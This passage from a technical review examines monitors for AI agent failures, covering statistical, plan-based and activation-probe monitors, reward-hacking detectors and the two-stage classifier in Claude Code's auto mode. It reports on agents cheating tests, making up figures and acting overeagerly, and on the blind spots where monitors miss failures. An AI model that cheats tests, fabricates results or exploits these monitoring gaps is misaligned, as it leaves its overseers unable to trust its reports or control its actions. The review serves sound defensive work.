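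The running sum also needs time to grow. Dubey compared the running-sum monitor with a simpler one that measures how far each step is from the healthy average and ignores earlier steps. When at least nine steps followed the injected fault, the running-sum monitor's recall was 40 points higher. With three steps or fewer, it was only 9 points higher. On datasets of short runs, the simpler monitor had the higher AUROC, at 0.848 against 0.777 on one of them.

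The shortage of steps was most severe on AFTraj-2K, where the monitor had the AUROC of 0.745 mentioned earlier but only 4.8% recall at the threshold for 5% false alarms. Both figures are possible because AUROC is the chance that a random failed run outscores a random healthy one, while recall at this threshold counts only the failed runs that score higher than about 95% of healthy runs. Suppose that of 100 healthy runs, 90 score about 1 and 10 score between 10 and 15, and that of 100 failed runs, 18 score 0, 77 score 2 and five score 20. The AUROC is then about 0.74. But limiting false alarms to five healthy runs requires a threshold of about 12, and only five failed runs score higher than that.

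In AFTraj-2K, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor caught none of them. Only 53 of the 771 failures had nine or more steps left after the error. The monitor caught about half of these, which made up most of its roughly 37 detections. On ATBench, the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs, six times its recall on AFTraj-2K. An operator could not have inferred this difference from the AUROCs, because the ATBench figure was only slightly higher, at 0.779.

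### Natural failures

Injected faults start at a known step and usually disrupt the agent's behaviour, but natural failures can be much less disruptive. In 30 runs without injected faults, Dubey found 11 failures, including three in which the agent made up a number. The monitor caught one of the three. Its AUROC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to give healthy runs higher suspicion scores than failed ones. Making up a number takes no extra steps and triggers no error, so it barely changes the telemetry.

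Those agents ran at a high temperature, and the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even after recalibration at that temperature. It did better on the runs first used to test the deterministic checks, where it caught 54% of failures at the low temperature and 40% at the high one, but it flagged about one healthy run in six at both. If 5% of an operator's runs failed, only about 14% of the runs it flagged would be failures, even with the low-temperature results.

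Three fabrications are too few to measure recall reliably, but these results give no evidence that this kind of telemetry can detect fabrications. The figure-tracing check is a more direct test for them.

### A monitor for plans

Trajectory Guard, the small network timed earlier at 32 milliseconds per check, also learns from normal examples. Its input is the task and a list of planned steps, without tool results. Advani trained it on 5,752 normal plans with two objectives. The first is to place a plan's representation close to that of its own task and far from those of other tasks, so that a good plan for the wrong request stands out. The second is to compress the plan into 128 numbers and reconstruct it, which works poorly if the steps are in an unusual order.

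Trajectory Guard's combined network had an F1 score of 0.88 on one set of plans and 0.94 on another. On the two sets combined, standard one-class methods scored between 0.53 and 0.69, while flagging every plan would score about 0.63. Trajectory Guard's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal plans. If 5% of all plans were faulty, roughly half of the plans it flagged would be faulty.

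Most of the faults in these results were artificial. GPT-5 made the faulty plans by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal ones, such as a search for new apps in a phone-support plan. This also made the plans longer, and Advani reports that the network reconstructs long plans less well even when they are valid. The monitor may therefore have caught some faulty plans partly because they were longer. The alarm threshold was also tuned on GPT-5's faults, so the monitor depended on examples of faults even though it was trained on normal plans.

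Trajectory Guard flagged 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections, but both contained only faulty runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. It might be useful for catching an irrelevant step in the agent's plan before work starts. It can't detect a false success or a corrupted tool result, because neither appears in a plan.

### Learning from how runs ended

PrefixGuard learns from failed runs as well as healthy ones. Huang and colleagues released it in May 2026 and revised it in September. It estimates the probability that a run will end in failure within the next $H$ steps. For a training run of $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ is

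$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run failed and } T - t \le H, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Only the last four steps of a failed run have the label 1 when $H=3$, but every step does when $H=\infty$. The operator needs only the final outcome to compute these labels, but a label of 1 doesn't mean that the agent made a mistake at that step.

Software first sorts the contents of each step into fields such as the tool, arguments, result and status. A language model proposes this sorting once, from twelve sample steps, and is not used for scoring. PrefixGuard then represents the fields by weighted word counts, as the false-success classifier does, and a small network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 events. These unnamed events are learned during training to help predict failure, so two different tool calls may count as the same event. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network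 that carries a memory from step to step, then uses the events to update the risk.

Huang and colleagues used runs from four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, specialised skills and command-line work. They set a threshold intended to flag at most 10% of successful runs. The table shows the shortest and longest horizons. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered. Random scoring would give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive labels. Warning time is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

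| Benchmark | Horizon | AUPRC | Random score | Recall | False-alarm rate | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 0.836 | 0.298 | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 0.953 | 0.805 | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-bench | 3 steps | 0.699 | 0.087 | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-bench | Unlimited | 0.855 | 0.434 | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 0.591 | 0.087 | 74% | 9% | 6% |
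| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 0.967 | 0.769 | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 0.556 | 0.070 | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 0.963 | 0.760 | 88% | 11% | 62% |

In all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than four older methods for monitoring logs and business processes. Its average lead over the best of them ranged from 12.0 points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena. The older methods also detected many failures, but usually just before the run ended.

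PrefixGuard's lead seems to come mostly from richer data. The older methods used little more than each step's tool and status, while PrefixGuard used the step's text. A plain network that averaged the same text features over the prefix, ignoring the order of the steps, did at least as well as PrefixGuard in 15 of the 24 settings. Memory helped mainly on WebArena and SkillsBench at short horizons. An operator could therefore try the plain network first.

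DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as an untrained judge, did much worse than PrefixGuard at the three-step horizon, with an AUPRC of 0.450 on WebArena and only 0.080 on SkillsBench. But the task was an odd one for a judge, because it had to predict that the run would both fail and end within three steps. PrefixGuard had thousands of examples from which to learn when runs end. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which is better at noticing a mistake.

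A larger concern, as with the false-success classifier, is that tasks in the test data also appear in the training data. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs but only 89 tasks, almost 400 runs per task, so a monitor could learn to recognise the hard tasks. That would be somewhat useful to a company whose agents repeat the same jobs, but it wouldn't show that the current run had gone wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on new tasks or agents.

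PrefixGuard takes little compute to run because it makes no language-model calls and does the same small amount of work at every step, however long the run. Training took two to five minutes on three of the benchmarks and between 45 minutes and about two hours on TerminalBench. Reviewing its alarms would probably take more effort than running it. If 5% of runs failed, only about 30% of alarms would be real, assuming the detection and false-alarm rates from τ²-bench with an unlimited horizon.

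### Explaining an alarm with a finite automaton

A risk of 0.97 doesn't tell an operator what to fix. PrefixGuard therefore builds a deterministic finite automaton, a small map of states in which each event leads from one state to exactly one other. It starts from a tree of all the event sequences in the training runs and merges two points, $u$ and $v$, if the shares of their prefixes labelled 1, $r_u$ and $r_v$, are close enough:

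$$|r_u - r_v| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\eta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}}\right).$$

Here $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of training prefixes ending at each point, and $\eta$ is 0.05. Two points with 100 prefixes each can merge if their shares differ by up to 27 percentage points, but with 10,000 each the limit is about 3 percentage points. The points that follow them must also be compatible for the merge to happen.

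The resulting maps average between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and keep about 91% of the GRU's AUPRC. In the phone-support run that triggered an alarm at step 13, the agent reached a state with a risk of 0.965 and returned to it at step 19 after more failed repairs. A successful run on the same task stayed in a low-risk state while the agent restored the service. An operator can find where the two paths diverge and read the original steps there.

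The automaton works less well for raising alarms. It raised none on WebArena, because many successful runs also passed through its riskiest state, and flagging even that state alone would have exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms. The GRU's scores are much finer-grained, so it makes sense to use it for alarms and the automaton for diagnosis.

Huang and colleagues also combined the automaton with five written rules for an online shop and checked 359 runs. They found violations in 19 of the 94 failures and in 21 of the 265 runs that passed the benchmark. In one task, a customer would rather exchange a pair of boots than return them if the agent couldn't do both. One agent processed a return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Another agent broke the same rule but completed the exchange first and passed.

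### When to raise the alarm

If only a few steps contain evidence of failure, labelling every step of a failed run as a failure gives a monitor many misleading examples. *When Evidence is Sparse* had three language models rate every turn in failed runs and conversations for relevance to the failure. Across five datasets, they rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant. The first such turn came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through.

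Those datasets differ from the PrefixGuard benchmarks, but the contrast raises doubts about very early warnings. On TerminalBench with an unlimited horizon, PrefixGuard raised its first alarm, on average, less than a third of the way through the failed runs it caught. It may have been detecting that the task was difficult, before the agent had done anything wrong.

The monitor in *When Evidence is Sparse* learns which turns matter from final outcomes alone. One network gives each turn $k$ a risk $s_k$, and another gives it a weight $\pi_k$. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction for a run of $T$ turns is

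$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_k s_k.$$

If one turn has a risk of 0.9 and 80% of the weight, and the others have a risk of 0.1, the prediction $r$ is 0.74. Training compares $r$ with the outcome, so weight shifts to the turns that distinguish failures from successes. The true weights depend on the whole run, so another network estimates them from the prefix. The monitor combines the largest contributions so far with an ordinary prediction from the whole prefix.

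A separate part of the system decides when to alert. Its training maximises

$$\alpha \times \text{accuracy} - (1-\alpha) \times \text{delay},$$

and the operator can choose $\alpha$ after training. A high value makes the monitor wait for stronger evidence, while a lower one gives earlier, less reliable alerts.

The table compares the system with a language model that estimates the risk after every turn. Accuracy is the highest each reached at any setting, using whichever of three language models did best on each dataset. Price and time are for GPT-5.2.

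| Dataset | Accuracy, trained monitor | Accuracy, language model | Price per check | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 87.4% | 87.2% | $0.0000075 against $0.02 | 34 ms against 3.6 s |
| AppWorld | 78.8% | 78.5% | $0.000025 against $0.03 | 112 ms against 3.5 s |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 94.3% | 96.6% | $0.000008 against $0.03 | 36 ms against 3.8 s |

The trained monitor and the language model were about equally accurate on customer support and AppWorld, and the language model was slightly better on ALFWorld. On a combined measure of accuracy and earliness, the trained monitor did 3% to 16% better in all five datasets. Its largest advantage was cost, since each check was 1,103 to 3,749 times cheaper, depending on the dataset. It was also 31 to 106 times faster. Prompt caching could narrow the price difference, but even with a 90% discount, the language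 model would cost more than 100 times as much per check.

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, finding the important turns helped much less with agents than with conversations. It raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer support but by only about two points on AppWorld and ALFWorld, where the margins of error overlap. The paper warns that a change of agent or domain may require retraining. Its smallest training set, from conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, had 813 examples. An operator without labelled runs would have to start with a language model and could switch to a statistical monitor once enough outcomes had accumulated.

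### A low-cost detector for reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing a task's automatic test without achieving the task's purpose. A coding agent might read the expected answers from the test file and print them. This resembles a false success, but the usual check on the final state also passes.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network on a laptop to detect such runs. Their data came from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of command-line tasks with tests that agents can cheat. Each run has three yes-or-no labels, for whether it passed, whether the agent cheated and whether its prompt told it to cheat. The network turns a run $\tau$ into a point $f(\tau)$ on a sphere. For two runs with label vectors $R_i$ and $R_j$, training minimises the average of

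$$\left(\lVert f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_j)\rVert_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\lVert R_i - R_j\rVert_1\right)^2.$$

Training moves runs with the same labels closer together and moves other runs further apart the more labels they differ on. A logistic regression then uses the runs' positions to classify them as cheating or honest.

On 690 runs from tasks absent from training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of the cheating at a 5% false-alarm rate. In a fairer comparison with GPT-5.4 as a judge, using the same 442 runs for both, the detector caught 91% and the judge caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues put the detector's cost at about a ten-thousandth of the judge's, but this rough estimate compares the detector's electricity cost with the judge's list price.

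The detector relies mostly on what the agent writes about its work. With that text removed, its AUROC fell to 0.621. A second network trained without the text reached an AUROC of 0.763 but caught only 23% of the cheating. The judge was less affected. In *Terminal Wrench*, its AUROC fell from 0.97 with the full reasoning to 0.92 with actions and results alone, though its recall at a 5% false alarm rate dropped from 82% to 44%.

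The detector's lead over the judge may partly come from how the data was made. The cheating agents had instructions to cheat, so a language model rewrote their reasoning to remove references to cheating, while the honest runs kept their original text. The detector could have learned to recognise the rewritten style from its training data, which the judge had never seen. The reasoning must also contain real evidence of cheating, because the judge did worse without it.

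*BenchShield* (2026), which describes a system for protecting agent tests from cheating, reports much worse results for detection from the run alone. A language model labelled each sampled run three times from the task, the trajectory and the test result. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. The percentages are consistent with 40 runs of each kind, so the estimates are rough, but the model did worse than chance. To determine the true labels, the researchers also used the tests' source code and records of what had affected the score, neither of which the model saw.

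Agents told to cheat may leave more obvious signs, which could explain the difference. All the cheating in Belenky and colleagues' training and test data came from agents told to cheat, running on three models, so it is unclear how much unprompted cheating their detector would catch.

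## Monitors that read the agent's internal activations

The monitors described so far read what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what came back. A company that runs the agent's model itself can also read the numbers the model computes before it writes anything.

### What an activation is, and who can read it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state, which the next layer uses to compute a new list. The model uses the final list to choose its next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. No single number has an obvious meaning, but applying a simple formula to the whole list can often reveal, for example, whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack.

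Reading activations adds very little computation because the agent already computes them in its forward pass, the calculation that produces each token. A linear score on 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion for every token it reads. Naagarajan and Streif scored whole runs in 0.35 to 1.14 milliseconds on one processor core.

Getting the activations out of the software that runs the model is harder. In *vLLM Hook v0* (March 2026), Ko and Chen described the limited access to internal states in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, and released a plug-in to extend that access. Versions from 0.18.0 onwards can export hidden states directly, according to Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documented method writes the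 states to shared storage and requires the operator to turn off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces, but it does not measure the resulting delay or cost.

An ordinary API customer receives text and sometimes token probabilities, so only the provider can run a monitor that reads activations. The customer has to work from the visible record, as *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) does for web-browsing agents.

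### Two ways to score an activation

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Training fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, and a logistic function can turn the score into a probability of failure. A probe is an outcome-supervised monitor when it is trained on labels for whether each run succeeded.

The other design is a one-class monitor. From successful runs alone, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number, then measures how far a new step lies from that mean:

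$$z = \frac{\lVert (h-\mu)/\sigma \rVert}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the activation. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ makes scores comparable between models, since a step that is one standard deviation off in every number has $z=1$ whatever the value of $d$. Naagarajan and Streif give a run the highest $z$ of any of its steps.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, with $\mu = (2, 0, -1)$ and $\sigma = (1, 0.5, 2)$ in successful runs.

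| Step | Activation | Standard deviations from the mean | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, 0.25, −2) | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5, 1) | −1, −1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (3, 1.5, 3) | 1, 3, 2 | 2.16 |

At step 3, $z = \sqrt{(1^2+3^2+2^2)/3} \approx 2.16$, which becomes the run's score. The second number moved by only 1.5, compared with 4 for the third, but it contributes most because it normally varies much less. If 90% of successful runs score below 2, a threshold of 2 falsely flags about 10% of successful runs. This run is above the threshold, so it is flagged.

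Now suppose a probe has learned $w = (0, 2, 0)$ and $b = -2$. Its score at step 3 is 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of failure. If the second number were −1.5 instead of 1.5, the probe's estimate would fall below 1%, but $z$ would still be 2.16 because the distance score does not depend on the direction of a deviation.

A probe and the distance score did about equally well on a set of 165 runs, with AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.781, when each successful run was left out of its own reference for the distance score. Naagarajan and Streif report that the probe did worse, but they compare it with an AUROC of 0.842 for the distance score, which came from comparing successful runs with a reference that included them. The set also had only 21 successful runs, very few for fitting the probe's 4,096 weights, so the probe would probably benefit more from extra data than the distance score would.

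### Detection results on SILENT-Bench

Naagarajan and Streif tested the distance score on SILENT-Bench, a collection of agent runs they built from τ-bench. In the main set of 660 runs, Llama 3.1 8B served airline and retail customers played by another open model. The 64 successful runs were the reference for the score. The monitor read the final layer's activation just before each of the agent's actions.

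| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated calls and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-24B judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The activation monitor scored highest, but counting steps worked almost as well on airline runs. Most of the lead over step count came from retail, where only 18 of 460 runs succeeded. The separate retail and airline columns matter because 96% of retail runs failed, compared with 77% of airline runs, so a monitor that only recognised retail conversations would score about 0.73 on all runs. The activation monitor's score doesn't depend on this shortcut, since it did equally well within each domain.

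The judge, Mistral-24B, labeled 99% of the runs failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to that verdict. Its result is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, because they tested one mid-sized model with one prompt and no access to the database. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one.

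The score for text similarity also depended on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o as the customer on the smaller set, text similarity scored 0.805 and activations scored 0.781. With an open model as the customer and the agent's settings unchanged, text similarity fell to 0.547 while activations scored 0.810. It is unclear which result is closer to what real customers would produce.

The two signals also caught partly different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange an order using the placeholder number #W0000000, which it had never looked up. The call read like a normal request, so only the activations were unusual. In an airline run, the agent handed the customer to a human as its first and only action, and only the text was unusual. At a threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, both monitors flagged 62 of the 144 failures, only the activation monitor flagged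 another 18, and only the text monitor flagged another 28. An operator who can read activations should therefore keep the text monitor too.

### Correcting for length and tool errors

Failed runs were longer on average, so a monitor could do well by measuring length indirectly. To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicted each score from the logarithm of transcript length, subtracted the prediction and recalculated the AUROC. The activation score's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so length accounted for part of its signal, but a useful part remained. Taking the highest step score may increase the overlap with length, because a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. Step count was a better predictor than transcript length, so correcting for step count might have reduced the AUROC further.

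A tool error is another easy clue, and a simple rule can detect it without activations. Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error from a separate pool, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. The activation score then had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). This result is the most relevant to silent failures and is only modestly better than chance. Activations seem to add some information about these failures, but not enough to find most of them without many false alarms.

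The score was also less consistent when failure meant a confident wrong answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across seven combinations of model and task, which covered maths problems and questions about financial reports. It beat text similarity in six of the seven, but transcript length beat it in two and tied with it in a third. Most SILENT-Bench failures are early stops, so results on that benchmark don't show how well activations would detect invented figures.

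On the smaller set, with the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the activation score caught 56% of failed runs. If 5% of an operator's runs failed, about 23% of the alarms would be real, too few to justify stopping runs automatically.

The reference is easy to build. On the smaller set, five successful runs worked almost as well as 21. Adding failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference did not lower the AUROC, because most steps in a failed run still look normal. Undetected false successes are therefore less of a problem for this monitor than for one that learns from whole transcripts.

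As with Dubey's monitor, changing the model requires a new reference or probe, because the numbers in the new model's activations don't have the same meaning. Smaller changes matter less. When Naagarajan and Streif raised the agent's temperature, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.814 for a new one.

### Predicting failure from the first round

Ruan and colleagues used probes to stop runs that were likely to fail. They tested three small open models on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each of the first six rounds, they trained a probe on the activation at the end of the agent's action. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 by the third.

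False alarms add up over repeated checks, so Ruan and colleagues set a limit on them for the whole run. They tried 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted false alarms among the six rounds and kept the one that saved the most tokens on validation data. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on separate test tasks.

| Task and model | One check, 10% false alarms | Up to six checks, 10% false alarms | Up to six checks, 5% false alarms |
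|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3 1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% |

Spreading the checks over several rounds helps most when the probe needs a round or two to become accurate. The savings are large, but with a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor stops one in ten runs that would have succeeded. That may be acceptable for a weak agent that fails often. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, the monitor would needlessly stop 9.5% of all runs and could prevent at most 5% from failing.

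A stricter limit takes more data to verify. If a monitor stops none of $n$ successful test runs, the operator can be 95% confident that it keeps at least a share $0.05^{1/n}$ of successful runs. Showing that it keeps at least 99% therefore takes at least 299 successful runs, even if the monitor stops none of them.

With false alarms limited to 5%, a monitor that used only visible behaviour saved less than one that used activations. The gap was largest on WebShop with Qwen3 1.7B, where the behavioural monitor saved 10% and the activation monitor saved 42%. However, the behavioural monitor had just five inputs, such as the number of tokens and earlier error messages. A monitor that reads the text, like PrefixGuard, might narrow the gap.

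A prediction made after one round may reflect a hard task rather than a mistake, as with PrefixGuard's earliest alarms. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same score, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5, no better than chance.

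To separate the two abilities, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. They tested monitors that included linear probes on the activations of two open coding agents, using recordings from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026). *Latent Programming Horizons* studies whether probes can predict the results of an agent's later edits. The early signal was weak both for probes and for monitors that read the visible run. Early monitors had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, but stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed token budget only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

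Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks absent from its training data, so it could not have memorised individual tasks, but it could still have learned what hard tasks have in common. The token savings would still be real, but an operator might get some of them more simply by screening tasks before the agent starts. SILENT-Bench's AUROC also compares runs of different tasks, so it too may partly reflect task difficulty. The studies also used different agents, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a stronger signal within tasks for weaker agents. The small models on TextCraft and WebShop may therefore show clearer signs of failure than the coding agents did.

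### Probes in production

The best-documented production probes are designed to detect misuse rather than task failure. They are still useful evidence about what probes cost and how they perform on long inputs, which is relevant because agent runs can also be very long.

Anthropic studied probes as a way to reduce the overhead of its constitutional classifiers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts asking for help with biological weapons. Their best probes were about as accurate as separate classifiers that need 2% to 9% of the main model's computation, and the simplest of these probes needed almost none. They also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier, reusing the computation of all the earlier layers. This classifier performed nearly as well as a fully retrained copy of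 the model.

The exact savings are unknown because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, and the published overheads (0.1% for a simple probe and 4.25% for a retrained layer) are only illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues also did not test the probes against people trying to evade them.

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts often close to a million tokens long.

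| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Probe, highest-scoring single tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
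| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score 0. The average is 5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about 0.001 in one of 900,000. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens avoids this, but a long prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score, and a probe that used this method flagged most ordinary long prompts. Scoring windows of ten tokens was a good compromise. It worked without training on long prompts, which Kramár and colleagues found 22 times as expensive as training on short ones.

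The same choice arises when an agent monitor combines the scores of many steps. One bad step among hundreds may barely change the average, while the highest score tends to rise with the length of the run. The SILENT-Bench monitor uses the highest score, and its τ-bench runs were far shorter than Gemini's longest prompts. An operator would need to check the monitor's false-alarm rate separately for long runs.

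The ten-token probe had an error rate of 2.64%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It was much weaker on multi-turn attacks, where the harmful purpose emerges gradually, and missed about twice as many as Flash. Probes could have the same difficulty with failures that build up over several steps of an agent's run, but Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs to the model, not runs in progress.

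## Cheap monitors first, an LLM judge second

Rules, statistical monitors and probes can check every step at almost no cost, but when failures are rare, many of their alarms are false. An LLM judge with access to the right evidence can clear some of those false alarms, but it costs much more. The usual compromise is escalation, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and the judge reads only what the monitor flags.

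### Cost and recall of two stages

Let $c_1$ be the cost of a first-stage check, $c_2$ the cost of a check by the judge, and $f$ the share of cases that the first stage passes on. Every case incurs the first cost, and a share $f$ also incurs the second, so

$$\text{cost per case} = c_1 + f c_2.$$

A failure leads to a final alarm only if both stages flag it. If $R_1$ is the first stage's recall and $R_2$ is the judge's recall on the failures it receives,

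$$\text{recall} = R_1 \times R_2.$$

Suppose a first-stage check costs 5% as much as a judge's check, catches 90% of failures, and sends 8% of all cases to the judge, which catches 80% of the failures it receives. Together, the two stages cost 5% + 8% = 13% as much as judging every case, and their recall is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If the judge would also catch 80% of failures when reading every case, adding the first stage saves 87% of the money and lowers recall by 8 percentage points.

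The judge cannot catch a failure that the first stage misses, so in this example even a perfect judge would raise recall only to 90%. Dubey's statistical monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K at its alarm threshold, so a judge that read only those alarms could catch no more than that. A first stage therefore needs a lower threshold than a monitor used alone. The table continues the example with invented figures for three thresholds, assuming that 5% of cases fail.

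| First-stage threshold | Cases passed on | First-stage recall | Cost, compared with judging everything | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4% | 60% | 9% | 48% |
| Medium | 8% | 90% | 13% | 72% |
| Low | 25% | 98% | 30% | 78% |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold more than doubles the cost and adds only six points of recall.

The saving also shrinks as failures become more common, because the first stage has to send the failures it catches to the judge. If 40% of runs fail and the first stage catches 90% of them, at least 36% of all runs go to the judge.

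Screening runs before the judge sees them can greatly improve precision. At the medium threshold, 80 of every 1,000 runs go to the judge, and 35 of those are healthy. If the judge clears 90% of the healthy ones, about 91% of the final alarms are real. The same judge reading all 1,000 runs would have a precision of about 30%. In practice the gain may be smaller, because the healthy runs that reach the judge already looked odd to the first monitor. If the judge wrongly flagged 40% of them, precision would be 72%.

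An operator also can't assume that the judge's overall recall applies to the cases it receives. Suppose that, of 100 failures, the first stage would catch 90 and the judge would catch 80 if it read everything. Run in sequence, they catch only the failures that both would catch, so the final recall is between 70% and 80%. Running two monitors in sequence loses little recall if they miss the same failures but more if they miss different ones, in which case letting either raise the alarm would catch more failures.

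Running several first-stage monitors together allows more failures to reach the LLM judge. Dubey compared two statistical monitors on 1,002 runs with injected faults. The running-sum monitor detected 645 of them, the simpler distance monitor detected 429, and 702 were detected by at least one. Combining monitors also produces more false alarms. If each of the two flags 5% of healthy runs, together they can flag up to 10%.

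### How auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, uses fixed rules and then two stages of judging. The rules decide which actions a judge needs to check at all:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check, as do actions that the user's own settings allow.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
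- Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model prompted as a judge. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the computer.

Some users had allowed whole categories of commands, such as any Python script, to run without approval prompts. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

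The classifier in the March design reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to approve an action wrongly, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on real overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

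Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up.

In the first stage, the classifier outputs a single yes-or-no token for whether to block, and its prompt tells it to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first stage's answer is to block. The same model then gets the same prompt with a different final instruction and reasons before it decides. The second stage can reuse almost the whole prompt from the cache.

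The first stage therefore saves money by generating fewer tokens, not by using a cheaper model. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 tokens, 9,500 of them already cached, and a reasoned verdict takes 500 tokens. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, a first-stage check costs about $0.0032 and a second-stage check $0.0070. If 8.5% of actions reach the second stage, the average cost per action is about $0.0038, a little under half the $0.0082 it would be if the model reasoned about every action. The saving in time is larger, because the reasoning takes 5 seconds at 100 tokens per second and only about one action in twelve has to wait for it.

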